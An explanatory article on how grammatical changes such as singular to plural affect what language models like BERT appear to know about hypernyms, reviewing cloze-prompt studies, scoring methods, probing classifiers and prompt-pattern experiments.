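# How changes of wording, such as singular to plural, affect what language models appear to know about word relations

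## How a language model is asked what kind of thing a word names

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. To find out what it has learned about word meanings, researchers often give it an unfinished sentence and look at which word it ranks first. That word can change when only the grammar of the sentence changes. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (2020), Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues tested BERT, a Google model from 2018, on the sentence "A car is a ___". Of nine category words, BERT ranked "vehicle" first. When they made both the sentence and the nine words plural ("Cars are ___"), it ranked "trees" first.

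Anyone who knows that a car is a vehicle doesn't have to learn separately that cars are vehicles, so a wrong answer to the plural question also casts doubt on a right answer to the singular one. During training, BERT may have learned a relation between the two meanings, or only that "vehicle" tends to follow the words "a car is a", which would help it complete the singular sentence but not the plural. Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart by changing a question's surface form, meaning its exact words and endings, without changing what it asks.

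### Hypernyms and answer keys

The car example involves a lexical relation, which is a relation between word meanings. In a kind-of relation, linguists call the more general word the hypernym and the more specific one the hyponym, so "bird" is a hypernym of "robin". Other lexical relations include part-of ("wall" and "building") and opposite-of. In most tests of the kind-of relation, the question contains the hyponym, called the target word, and the model has to find the hypernym.

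Researchers score a model's answers against a list of correct ones, which they usually take from one of two sources. One is WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. It groups words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense, and links the sets by relations such as kind-of. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding (2026)* defines a word's hypernym chain as the path along the kind-of links between the word's concept and the root of the hierarchy. An oak is a tree and, further up the chain, a plant, so "An oak is a ___" has several correct answers.

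Category norms come from people instead. In 1957, Cohen and colleagues gave participants 43 categories and had them write down as many members of each as they could think of in 30 seconds (recounted in Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*). In 1969, William Battig and William Montague extended the collection to 56 categories and 2,082 category-member pairs. The nine category words in the car experiment come from their list. Norms favour familiar words and usually assign each one to a single category.

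The two keys sometimes differ. *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting* (Hanna and Mareček, 2021) points out that WordNet omits "boat" from the hypernyms of "yacht". A key that lists only "tree" for "oak" makes "plant" an error. Words with two senses cause more trouble. "Orange" is a fruit and a colour, and if a test has one item for each but counts only the model's first answer, even a perfect model gets one of the two wrong. Cao and colleagues therefore accept a set of answers for each target word. They added WordNet hypernyms for every sense of the word, including hypernyms two steps up the hierarchy, which raised the average number of accepted hypernyms from 1.2 to 8.9. The same model will score higher on the same words under such a key than under a single-answer key.

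### From probabilities to an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, in BERT's case, about 30,000. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) note that "Togo" is one token in the version of BERT that ignores capital letters but two, "To" and "go", in the version that keeps them. Plurals often split in the same way. Hanna and Mareček used only singular prompts because the gap in a prompt holds one token, and their hypernyms were all single tokens in the singular but often several in the plural.

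At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $s_v$ is the score of token $v$, its probability is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A causal language model, the type behind current chatbots, bases the scores on the preceding text alone, so it estimates $p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$. Multiplying these values over all positions gives the probability of a whole sentence. A masked language model such as BERT learns to fill gaps, and for a gap at position $i$ it uses the words on both sides. Cao and colleagues put the gap at the very end of all their prompts, so that neither type would have more to go on than the other.

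A sentence with a gap is called a cloze prompt. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models (2021)* traces the technique to work by Taylor in 1953. Psychologists give people the unfinished sentence and call the share who choose a given word that word's cloze probability. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, took sentences such as "A robin is a ___" from an older experiment in this tradition and recorded the probabilities BERT gave to words in the gap. A full stop after the gap made BERT more likely to predict one complete word rather than the start of a phrase.

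Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, used the same method on tens of thousands of stored facts. They wrote each fact as a sentence, removed one element and checked how highly a model ranked the missing word. In one item, "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", the missing word is a hypernym. The larger of two BERT models gave "dogs" a probability of about 74%, "breeds" 11% and "dog" 9%. The answer key listed "dog", so BERT's first choice counted as wrong, even though it differed only by the plural "s" and the wording of the sentence nearly requires a plural.

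The choice of "a" or "an" in the prompt can also hint at the answer. Ettinger found that BERT's top completions for "A hammer is a ___" included "tool" and "weapon", while those for "A hammer is an ___" included "object" and "instrument". Ravichander and colleagues always used the article that fitted the correct answer, so their prompts contained this hint. Cao and colleagues ran each prompt with both articles and merged the results.

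### Looking inside the model instead

A second method directly examines the vectors, long lists of numbers, that a model uses to represent words. Researchers train a small separate program, called a probing classifier, to predict some property from these vectors. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors carry information about that property.

Ravichander and colleagues trained a classifier to decide from BERT's vectors whether one word was a hypernym of another. Its input was the vectors for the two words, each used in a sentence from Wikipedia, along with the vectors' difference and element-by-element product. Half the pairs were hypernym pairs, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On hyponyms absent from the training data, the classifier reached 92.8% when their hypernyms had appeared in training, but only 58.5% when the hypernyms were new as well. This means that what it learned about categories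 such as "vehicle" or "bird" carried over poorly to other categories.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains why high scores from such classifiers are hard to interpret. The classifier may have memorised its training data. Researchers can check for this by training it again on randomly assigned labels and subtracting that score from the first. A deeper problem is that the language model may never use the information the classifier finds in the model's vectors.

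Cloze prompts avoid both problems because they involve no extra training and record the model's own predictions. But each prompt tests only one wording, and a bad wording can hide what the model has learned. Petroni and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound on a model's knowledge.

Researchers can also ask a chatbot directly. *Inferring Adjective Hypernyms with Language Models* (2025) reports a test that instructs a model to list possible words, separated by commas, and scores its answer. Researchers still use gap probabilities too, as Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) did in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* with models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

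### Scoring the answer

Suppose a model completes "A sparrow is a ___", where the key holds "bird", with these invented probabilities:

| Completion | Probability | On the list of categories? |
|---|---|---|
| sparrow | 0.40 | no |
| bird | 0.25 | yes |
| pigeon | 0.10 | no |
| tree | 0.02 | yes |
| fish | 0.01 | yes |
| tool | 0.005 | yes |

The remaining probability is spread over all other words, none of which has more than 0.09. Open-vocabulary scoring ranks every word in the model's vocabulary, so "sparrow" ranks first and the answer is wrong. If closed-vocabulary scoring is used instead, only the four words on the list are compared and "bird", the right answer, ranks first, though the model and its probabilities are the same.

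For "A robin is a ___", Ravichander and colleagues found "robin" ranked first and "bird" second in the open vocabulary, but "bird" first among the nine categories. Ettinger's results for 18 nouns show how much a score can depend on how answers are counted. The larger BERT put the correct category first for 44.4% of the nouns and among its first five words for all of them. Every miss repeated the target word, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which is true but uninformative.

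Those two percentages are values of P@k, the share of items whose correct answer is among the model's *k* most probable answers. In the invented example P@1 is 0 and P@5 is 1. Mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit for near misses. Each item scores one divided by the rank of the correct answer, and the scores are then averaged:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

The answer to the sparrow item has rank 2, so the item scores 1/2. An item whose answer has rank 1 scores 1, and Hanna and Mareček give 0 to an item whose answer is missing from the top five. The mean score for these three items would be (1/2 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.5.

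Open scoring penalizes models for giving a correct hypernym that the answer key lacks. Closed scoring can be too lenient, because some word on the list always wins, however improbable it is, and blind guessing among nine categories is right about 11% of the time. The "trees" result means that BERT ranked "trees" above eight other category words after "Cars are". It isn't evidence that BERT would produce the sentence "Cars are trees" if it could choose from its whole vocabulary.

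A true completion can also have a low probability. Richardson and colleagues stress that a model splits the total probability among competing next words. The small model SmolLM2, for example, gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.55% as the continuation of "A computer is not an ___". The statement is true, but they estimated that some fifty other continuations were also plausible.

Closed scoring can also handle words that are split into several tokens. Wiland and colleagues insert each candidate into the sentence and score the whole sentence. In their example about the capital of Uganda, "Kampala" gets a log-likelihood of −6.2 and "Bandar Seri Begawan" gets −7.1, so "Kampala" ranks first. The two can be compared even though the second name spans several tokens. For a causal model, the score is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. For a masked model, they approximate this score by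 hiding each token in turn, along with any later tokens of the same word.

### Same question, different form

Researchers have mainly varied a question's grammatical number ("Robins are ___"), its wording ("A robin is a type of ___"), or the name it uses for a thing (Bombay instead of Mumbai). The right answer should stay the same in each case, apart from its ending ("bird" or "birds").

The size of an edit doesn't reliably show whether it preserves meaning. Adding only the word "not" to "A robin is a ___" makes "bird" a false completion. Richardson and colleagues use logic to express the difference between paraphrase and negation. Let $M(a)$ mean that the model accepts a certain word as the completion of sentence $a$. If $b$ is a paraphrase of $a$, then $M(a) \leftrightarrow M(b)$ should hold, meaning that the model accepts the word in both sentences or in neither. If $b$ is the negation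 of $a$, then $M(a) \oplus M(b)$ should hold, meaning that the model accepts the word in exactly one of them. Researchers need both kinds of test because a model that always completed sentences about a robin with "bird" would pass every paraphrase test but fail every negation test.

The experiments on form all rest on the reasoning that someone who knows that robins are birds should say so in both the singular and the plural. Ravichander and colleagues apply this to BERT. If the model ranks "bird" first in the singular sentence because it has general knowledge of what robins are, it should rank "birds" first in the plural sentence, since the fact does not depend on the number of the noun. If it doesn't, either the first answer depended on something peculiar to the singular sentence, or the plural sentence prevented the model from producing what it had learned. The argument also assumes that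 the two sentences are exactly equivalent as questions, which later work on the properties of things gives some reason to doubt.

Ravichander and colleagues apply this standard by reporting paired accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every form. Paired accuracy can't be calculated from separate scores for each form. If a model gets seven of ten items right in the singular and five in the plural, it may have answered between two and five correctly in both.

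Someone who wants to extract facts from a language model needs only one wording that works. Petroni and colleagues count a fact as known if the model can fill the gap in a sentence that expresses it. They compare this with a database, which may store employment under "works-for" and return nothing for "is-working-for", even though it contains the fact. Ravichander and colleagues accept this approach for models used as tools, but they object to concluding from a correct completion that the model understands what a robin is.

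## The singular and plural test of BERT

In 1983, Ira Fischler and colleagues recorded people's brain responses to short sentences that were either true ("A robin is a bird") or false ("A robin is a tree"). They built the sentences from 18 nouns and nine category words. Ettinger turned these words into cloze prompts for BERT, replacing the ambiguous "bass" with "salmon". Ettinger tested BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and BERT-large, which has 340 million.

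When any word in the vocabulary could fill the blank, BERT-base ranked the right category first for seven of the 18 nouns and BERT-large for eight. Both models had the category among their top five words every time. Ettinger also compared the probabilities of the true category and a false one, such as "bird" and "tree" after "A robin is a ___". Both models gave the true category the higher probability for all 18 nouns, by more than 0.01 in every case but one. Ettinger concluded that BERT was "very strong at associating nouns with hypernyms", although both models still gave "bird" the higher probability after "A robin is not a ___".

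Ettinger also acknowledged that the test sets were small. A perfect score on 18 nouns is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 81%. That calculation assumes the nouns were chosen at random, but Fischler's list has familiar words like "robin", "car" and "hammer".

### From 18 nouns to 576

Ravichander and colleagues kept the nine categories (bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable) and searched WordNet for more members of each. They excluded names and any noun with more than one WordNet sense, and ended up with 576 items. The one-sense rule avoids the trouble with words like "orange", but it also favours rarer words, such as "imaret" (a hostel for pilgrims), because common words tend to have several senses.

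*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a limitation because most words in ordinary text have several senses. *BALAUR* (Mircea and Cheung, 2023) uses 5,217 prompts that include such words, go beyond the nine categories and allow several right answers. Cheung also worked on the 2020 study, but the newer prompts are all singular, so they don't repeat its main comparison, between singular and plural.

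For each of the 576 items, Ravichander and colleagues wrote a singular and a plural prompt. They scored both with a closed vocabulary of the nine category words. Several things change between the two prompts:

| | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Article before the target word | A | none |
| Target word | robin | robins |
| Verb | is | are |
| Article before the gap | a | none |
| Candidate answers | bird, insect, fish... | birds, insects, fish... |

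A fall in accuracy could come from any of these changes or from several together. The article before the gap is a particular problem because "insect" is the only one of the nine category words that starts with a vowel, so the "an" in "A bumblebee is an ___" reveals the answer. The plural prompt has no such cue, which may explain some of the lost accuracy on insects. For the other eight categories, "a" only rules out "insect".

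Ravichander and colleagues don't state which size of BERT they used, but their results suggest it was BERT-base. They report an open-vocabulary score of 38.9% on Ettinger's 18 nouns, the same score Ettinger found for BERT-base. Their model also completed "A robin is a ___" with "robin", whereas Ettinger's BERT-large ranked "bird" first.

### The fall from singular to plural

BERT chose the right category for 67.5% of the 576 items in the singular and 44.1% in the plural, but it was right in both forms for only 36.6%. Ravichander and colleagues report open-vocabulary scores only for the singular, and these were lower. The right category came first for 23.1% of the items. It was among the first five words for 49.0%, compared with 100% for the 18 familiar nouns.

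The percentages convert into numbers of items:

| | Plural right | Plural wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular right | 211 | 178 | 389 |
| Singular wrong | 43 | 144 | 187 |
| Total | 254 | 322 | 576 |

BERT got 389 items right in the singular, and 211 of those (54%) right in the plural as well. Someone who saw only the singular score would credit BERT with knowing nearly twice as many categories as it named correctly in both forms.

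However, whatever helped BERT with the singular prompt carried over to the plural to some extent. Of the 187 items that BERT got wrong in the singular, it got only 23% right in the plural. If success in one form had no bearing on the other, BERT would have been right in both forms for about 172 items (389 × 254 / 576), but it was right in both for 211.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives an idea of whether chance could explain the fall. It uses only the items whose result changed. If grammatical number made no difference, the 221 changed items should split about evenly, with roughly 110 right only in the singular and 110 right only in the plural. With $b$ for the singular-only successes and $c$ for the plural-only ones, the test statistic is

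$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(178-43)^2}{178+43} = \frac{18{,}225}{221} \approx 82.5$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in 5% of cases, and a value of 82.5 or higher with a probability of about $10^{-19}$.

That figure overstates the certainty of the result, because the test treats the 576 items as independent when they have only nine different answers among them. If BERT gives "vehicles" a low probability after "are" whatever the sentence is about, many items with that answer will fail for the same reason. Scores for each category would show how much this matters, but Ravichander and colleagues report only totals for the large set.

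The 18 original nouns could not settle whether changing singular to plural affects BERT's accuracy. Under closed scoring, BERT got all 18 right in the singular and 14 in the plural, so all four items that changed went from right to wrong. If the plural had no real effect, four changes would still all go in the same direction one time in eight by chance.

Ravichander and colleagues print BERT's three highest-ranked categories for six items:

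| Singular prompt | Ranking | Plural prompt | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a ___ | bird, flower, tree | robins are ___ | flowers, birds, trees |
| A trout is a ___ | fish, bird, tool | trout are ___ | fish, trees, birds |
| A car is a ___ | vehicle, building, tool | cars are ___ | trees, vehicles, fish |
| An aircraft is a ___ | vehicle, bird, building | aircraft are ___ | fish, trees, buildings |
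| A bumblebee is an ___ | insect, bird, flower | bumblebees are ___ | birds, insects, flowers |
| A bedbug is an ___ | insect, tool, vegetable | bedbugs are ___ | fish, flowers, insects |

In three of the five plural failures, BERT still ranked the right category second. "Aircraft" is the most useful example because it has the same form in the singular and the plural. An unfamiliar plural noun therefore can't explain why BERT switched from "vehicle" to "fish", so the cause must be the articles, the verb or the new list of candidates.

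"Fish" doesn't change in the plural either. It is among BERT's top three predictions for four of the six plural prompts but only one of the singular ones. This may be because "fish" is also a singular noun and a verb, which makes it more common than plurals such as "vehicles", and BERT may favour it when the sentence gives few clues. Six chosen examples are too few to tell whether this is the reason.

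Ravichander and colleagues also compared the probabilities themselves, and for all 18 nouns BERT gave the correct category a higher probability in the singular than in the plural. This is weaker evidence than the rankings, because an adjective can follow "are" as easily as a noun can, and any probability BERT gives to adjectives leaves less for the nine categories.

### How much the sentence helped

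A model can do well on a nine-way choice without grasping the kind-of relation. "Robin" and "bird" turn up in similar texts, and "robin" and "vehicle" mostly don't, so a rough sense of which words belong together helps a lot. Ravichander and colleagues used two sorts of comparison to measure how much it helps.

In one comparison, they gave BERT a control prompt that contained only the target word and a gap, as in "robin ___", and so expressed no relation. In the other, they used word2vec, GloVe and FastText, older programs that assign each word one fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in. They took as the answer the category word whose vector was closest in direction to the target word's. They also calculated the score of a model that always answers with the most common category.

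| Accuracy (%) | 18 nouns, singular | 18 nouns, plural | 576 items, singular | 576 items, plural | 576 items, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common category | 11.1 | 11.1 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| FastText | 22.2 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 1.9 |
| GloVe | 88.9 | 100 | 58.2 | 50.2 | 35.2 |
| word2vec | 83.3 | 100 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 43.8 |
| BERT, control prompt | 44.4 | 55.6 | 30.6 | 39.8 | 20.7 |
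| BERT, full sentence | 100 | 77.8 | 67.5 | 44.1 | 36.6 |

On the 576 items, the full sentence raised BERT's singular accuracy from 30.6% to 67.5%, a gain of 37 points. In the plural, using a full sentence such as "robins are ___" instead of "robins ___" raised accuracy by only about four points, or 25 items.

With the control prompt, BERT's accuracy rose by nine points in the plural, so it could connect "robins" with "birds" at least as well as "robin" with "bird". The fall with the other prompt therefore came mostly from losing the help that the words "A ... is a" had given.

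Subtracting the control score gives only a rough measure of what the sentence contributed, because the control prompt is odd text. English sentences seldom open with a bare singular noun, and a word like "Hood" fits easily in a gap after "robin". A bare plural is a more natural opening, which may be why the control score rose. If the singular control is unfairly hard, 37 points overstates the sentence's contribution in the singular. The small gain in the plural doesn't depend on how hard the singular control is.

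Word2vec, released in 2013, beat BERT in the plural by more than ten points. On the stricter measure, which required correct answers in both forms, word2vec scored 43.8% and BERT 36.6%. Of the items it got right in the singular, word2vec also got 72% right in the plural, compared with 54% for BERT. Word2vec compares only the vectors for words such as "robins" and "birds", so its errors cannot come from processing a sentence incorrectly. In the singular, BERT led word2vec by only seven points, so similarity alone could account for a large part of BERT's 67.5%.

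Word2vec's score on the large set fell six points in the plural and GloVe's fell eight, so some of BERT's 23-point fall may come from the plural nouns themselves, many of which are rare. On the 18 familiar nouns, word2vec and GloVe had perfect plural scores, and BERT with the full sentence was the only strong method that got worse.

### Sentences from Wikipedia

Ravichander and colleagues also tested whether BERT could find the category in natural text. They took Wikipedia sentences that contained a target word but not its hypernym, and replaced the target word with a blank. For example, "A robin perches in its nest" would become "A ___ perches in its nest", and the correct answer among the same nine categories would be "bird".

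A sentence had to meet three conditions. First, the category word had to make sense in it, which rules out a sentence about the New York Public Library firing someone, since a building can't fire anyone. Second, the context had to point to the right category. A sentence about a charity trying to save the robin fails this condition because charities can save insects too. Finally, the sentence had to stay true after the replacement, which rules out a sentence about the largest salmon in a lake, since that salmon may not be the largest fish. The researchers found suitable sentences for 186 of the target words.

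BERT chose the right category in 73.7% of them. That is higher than its singular score of 67.5%, but the two figures cover different items, and the most common category makes up 31.7% of the smaller set compared with 22.9% of the larger one.

Unlike the other tests, the Wikipedia test also leaves out the word "robin", so BERT can't use anything it has learned about robins. It has to work out from the nest and the perching that a bird would fit. Success shows that BERT can match a category to a description, but not that it connects this category with a particular noun.

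For the 186 target words with a Wikipedia sentence, Ravichander and colleagues calculated how often BERT was right in all three contexts (singular, plural and natural). BERT scored 33.3%, barely above the 31.7% for a model that always gives the same answer. Such a model is perfectly consistent without using any knowledge of the words, so its score is the baseline for any test that requires several right answers at once. On the singular-plural pairs, BERT scored 36.6%, compared with 22.9% for the same-answer model.

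### Kinds of error

To see what BERT predicted when it failed, Ravichander and colleagues sampled 50 prompts from the large set and sorted the open-vocabulary answers:

| Answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A general word, often a part of speech | 30% | An imaret is a noun |
| A correct hypernym outside the nine categories | 14% | |
| A fragment of the target word | 12% | A penknife is a pen |
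| The target word itself | 10% | A yacht is a yacht |
| No clear source | 34% | |

About a quarter of these answers are true: the repetitions and the hypernyms missing from the key. Ravichander and colleagues therefore rely on closed scoring for their main comparison.

Some of BERT's answers were fragments of the word in the prompt. Repeating part of a word often gives the right answer, because English compounds usually name their category in the last part, as "steamboat" does. But for "penknife", BERT answered "pen" instead of "knife". Of the 17 answers with no clear source, three were "horse" and two were "dog". Ravichander and colleagues suggest that BERT may fall back on certain words when a prompt is unfamiliar.

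All the examples are singular, so this analysis describes BERT's weaknesses with rare nouns in general. It doesn't explain why BERT handled a noun correctly in the singular but not in the plural.

### Word frequency and memorisation

BERT may do best on the words that occurred most often in its training text. Ravichander and colleagues counted how often each target word occurs in Wikipedia. The words whose category BERT recognised occurred 5,098 times on average, and the others 4,360 times. The difference was significant (p < 0.05) in a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares the ranks of the words instead of the raw counts.

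The averages differ by only 17%. A few very common words can also dominate such an average, because word frequencies are extremely uneven. Frequency seems to matter, but these figures give no reason to think it explains most of BERT's failures.

They also examined the effect of exact wording by searching Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text, for sentences containing "[target word] is a [hypernym]". For the pairs found in this pattern, BERT was right 78.3% of the time, "considerably higher" than its average. They suggest that BERT may be acting as a "sophisticated n-gram index" (an n-gram is a run of *n* words), which would mean that it looks up phrases from its training text.

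If the average in question is the singular score of 67.5%, the contrast with pairs that never occur in the pattern must be larger than 11 points, since the average includes the pairs that do. How much larger depends on the share $s$ of pairs that occur in it, which they don't report. The accuracy on the remaining pairs would be

$$a = \frac{67.5 - 78.3\,s}{1 - s}$$

If Wikipedia stated a quarter of the pairs in the pattern, BERT would score about 64% on the rest, and if it stated half of them, about 57%. Either way, BERT would still get most of the unstated pairs right. Retrieval of exact sentences therefore can't fully explain its performance, though word2vec's score of 60.6% shows that similarity between words could explain most of what remains.

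The 78.3% is also not proof that BERT memorised the sentences. A pair that appears as "X is a Y" probably appears together in many other sentences too, and is likely to consist of a well-known thing and its usual category. Any of these differences could make the pair easier for BERT. To separate their effects, researchers would have to control the training text, for instance by removing the "X is a Y" sentences for some pairs and retraining the model.

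Memorisation is consistent with BERT doing worse in the plural, where a stored singular sentence would not help. But if BERT relies on memorised sentences, it should also do well in the plural on pairs that occur as "Xs are Ys", and Ravichander and colleagues give no figures for that pattern.

### The classifier test

The plural prompts test whether BERT can apply a fact about a word in a new sentence. Ravichander and colleagues used the probing classifier, a small network with one hidden layer of 300 units, to test whether BERT's vectors represent the kind-of relation in a way that generalizes to new words.

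They made the wrong pairs hard to detect. A false hypernym always came from the same broad group as the true one (animals, plants or objects), so "skyscraper" might appear with "vehicle" but not with "bird". Each test used between 112 and 232 pairs. The results, averaged over three divisions of the data, were:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, hypernyms seen in training | Accuracy, hypernyms new |
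|---|---|---|
| BERT vector of the category word only | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| Fixed vectors of both words, best of the three programs | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| BERT vectors of both words | 92.8% | 58.5% |

With only the category word as input, the classifier did no better than guessing, so it could not succeed by always answering yes for a category such as "vehicle". To reach 92.8%, it had to use the vectors of nouns absent from its training data to determine, for example, that a noun named a vehicle. BERT's vectors must contain a good deal of information about categories, far more than the fixed vectors do.

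This advantage almost disappeared with new hypernyms, where BERT scored 58.5% and fixed vectors scored 58.2%. The classifier had few categories to learn from, since the set contains only nine and some were kept for testing.

In 79.4% of all its errors, the classifier accepted a false pair. If that share applies to the test with new hypernyms, the classifier accepted about 83% of the true pairs and 66% of the false ones in that test. It would then have been responding largely to whether two words belonged to the same broad group.

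Ravichander and colleagues are careful to say that they found no general hypernymy function "discoverable by the probing classifier". Another classifier might find one. Cao and colleagues raised this objection in 2026, arguing that the earlier method joins two word vectors end to end and so examines a space of word pairs, which is not the space in which the model places its words. They used a classifier that scores each relation $r$ between a target word $w$ and another word $v$ as

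$$z_r = e_w^{\top} W_r\, e_v$$

Here $e_w$ and $e_v$ are the model's vectors for the two words, and $W_r$ is the matrix the classifier learns for the relation. For a given target word, the formula defines a flat boundary in the model's vector space, and the classifier succeeds if words in the same relation to the target fall on the same side.

The nouns in this experiment came from SemCor, a collection of texts annotated with the WordNet sense of each word. No word appeared in both training and test, even in another form, so if "leg" was in the training set, "legs" was not in the test set. The classifier was also trained on random vectors, and that score was subtracted from the results. Under these conditions, words in one-directional relations such as hypernymy still occupied fairly distinct regions. The models reflected only moderately well the logical properties of these relations, such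 as the rule that if a robin is a bird and birds are animals, then a robin is an animal.

A larger model also seems to help. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained classifiers to sort word pairs into hypernyms, hyponyms, synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words, again with no word shared between training and test. Using each model's best layer, the classifier recognised 54% of hypernym pairs with Pythia-70M, 56% with GPT-2 and 75% with the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing among the five classes would give 20%, so the classifier can detect the relation between words it has never seen. These figures can't be compared directly with the 58.5% for BERT, which comes from a yes-or-no test with deliberately similar wrong answers.

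### What Ravichander and colleagues concluded

Ravichander and colleagues use terms from linguistics to describe the two experiments. Syntagmatic generalisation means applying a fact in different sentences, as in the change from singular to plural. Paradigmatic generalisation means extending a relation to new words, as in the classifier test. They found that BERT's apparent knowledge of hypernyms did not generalise in either way.

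They call their main conclusion "cautionary". When BERT scores well on a test of some ability, they write, "it does not necessarily follow that BERT 'understands' a concept", nor should anyone expect it to apply the concept in every suitable context. They recommend that researchers accompany such scores with consistency checks and controls.

Later papers often credit them with a simpler conclusion than they drew. In their 2024 evaluation, Cao and colleagues report the fall from 0.68 to 0.44 and give the conclusion as "BERT's hypernymy knowledge is not robust". Hanna and Mareček write that BERT "fails" with plural target words, which is too strong for a model that got 254 of 576 right when choosing among nine options.

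Ravichander and colleagues add that the wording of a cloze prompt can make a model appear to understand when it is only matching a familiar pattern. They apply this warning to successes such as "A robin is a bird". The opposite risk is that the wording hides what the model has learned. This applies to "Robins are ___", which may be a poor way to ask BERT for a category.

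## Asking for the same category with other sentence patterns

Dictionaries state outright that a robin is a bird, but other texts more often mention it in passing, in phrases like "birds such as robins". A model that learned about categories from ordinary text might do better with this such-as pattern than with a definitional pattern like "A robin is a bird".

Computational linguists studied such phrases long before BERT. Hearst (1992), in *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora*, used them to collect category members from text. From one of her examples, "the bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang", readers who have never heard of an ndang can tell that it is a kind of bow lute. Hearst looked for patterns that occur often, in many types of text, and almost always express the kind-of relation. Besides "such as", her patterns include "and other" ("temples, treasuries, and other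 important civic buildings"), "or other", "including" and "especially".

A search for these patterns misses most pairs. In 8.6 million words of an encyclopedia, Hearst found 7,067 sentences with "such as", but only 152 relations between nouns without modifiers. The search can connect two words only if they occur together in exactly the right arrangement, a problem that *Hearst Patterns Revisited* (2018) calls "extreme sparsity". With a language model, researchers can avoid this problem by putting any noun into the pattern and leaving a gap for the category, even if the training text never contained that phrase.

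### Ten prompts for 863 words

Hanna and Mareček tested BERT-base on 863 words in 25 categories from Battig and Montague's norms. They put each word, always in the singular, into ten kinds of prompt and let any word in BERT's vocabulary fill the gap.

The table gives P@1 for each prompt, with "robin" as the target word and "sparrow" as another member of its category. In the first column of scores, a repetition such as "A robin is a robin" counts as an error. The scores in the second column exclude the target word from BERT's answers, so the next word moves up.

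| Prompt | P@1 (%) | P@1 without the target word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A robin is a ___ | 30.3 | 38.7 |
| A robin is a type of ___ | 16.2 | 31.4 |
| My favorite ___ is a robin | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| a ___, such as a robin | 48.3 | 50.3 |
| Handwritten sentence, then "A robin is a ___" | 42.5 | 44.8 |
| Sentence from SemCor, then "A robin is a ___" | 29.7 | 33.6 |
| A robin is a ___. So is a sparrow. | 51.7 | 57.4 |
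| The same, with FastText choosing the second word | 41.2 | 47.2 |
| My favorite ___ is either a robin or a sparrow (FastText) | 38.5 | 38.6 |
| Average of "is a", "is an" and "is a type of" | 29.8 | 38.2 |

All ten rows use the same words and the same answer key. The score was 18 points higher with "such as" than with "is a", and 32 points higher than with "is a type of". Although "such as" and "is a type of" are both singular prompts, the gap between them is wider than the 23 points BERT lost in the singular and plural test.

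Adding a handwritten sentence for context, as in "An apple tastes good. An apple is a ___", raised the score by 12 points, though Hanna and Mareček admit that these sentences may have contained clues to the category. Sentences that a program selected from SemCor didn't help. BERT often continued the topic of the sentence instead of naming a category.

BERT also got some answers wrong because of the article before the gap. Most of the prompts have "a" there, which doesn't fit "animal" or "instrument", and BERT missed both categories even when the prompt named a second member.

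### Why "a type of" did worse

"A robin is a type of ___" states the relation more explicitly than "A robin is a ___", and it has no "a" right before the blank to rule out "animal". It still scored only about half as high. Hanna and Mareček suggest that the wording is less common in BERT's training text.

Jain and Espinosa Anke (2022), in *Distilling Hypernymy Relations from Language Models*, counted 14,503 occurrences of "is a type of" in that text, compared with about 9.3 million of "is a". But the rarer wording worked much better in their own experiments, which used language models to arrange terms from fields such as food and science into hierarchies. "Is a type of" had an average F-score of 25.5, compared with 7.4 for "is a". The F-score combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of true links found. They attribute the difference to ambiguity, since "is a" can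 introduce many things besides a category. Rarity alone therefore doesn't explain the low score in the earlier experiment.

The second column of the table shows that BERT's repetition of the target word also contributed to the gap between the two prompts. Removing that word raised the "type of" score by 15 points, which means that for about 130 of the 863 words BERT ranked the word itself first and the right category second. It raised the "is a" score by only eight points, which narrowed the gap from 14 points to seven. When Hanna and Mareček also accepted any hypernym from WordNet, the scores were 46.6% for "is a" and 43.0% for "is a type of". Repetitions and correct answers missing from the key therefore accounted for about three quarters of the original gap.

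However, a repetition is a worse answer to the explicit question, because "a robin is a robin" is true but a robin isn't a type of robin. Some of BERT's other answers also didn't fit the words "type of". For the colour mauve, it gave "wine", "coffee" and "grape", which can be mauve but aren't categories that mauve belongs to.

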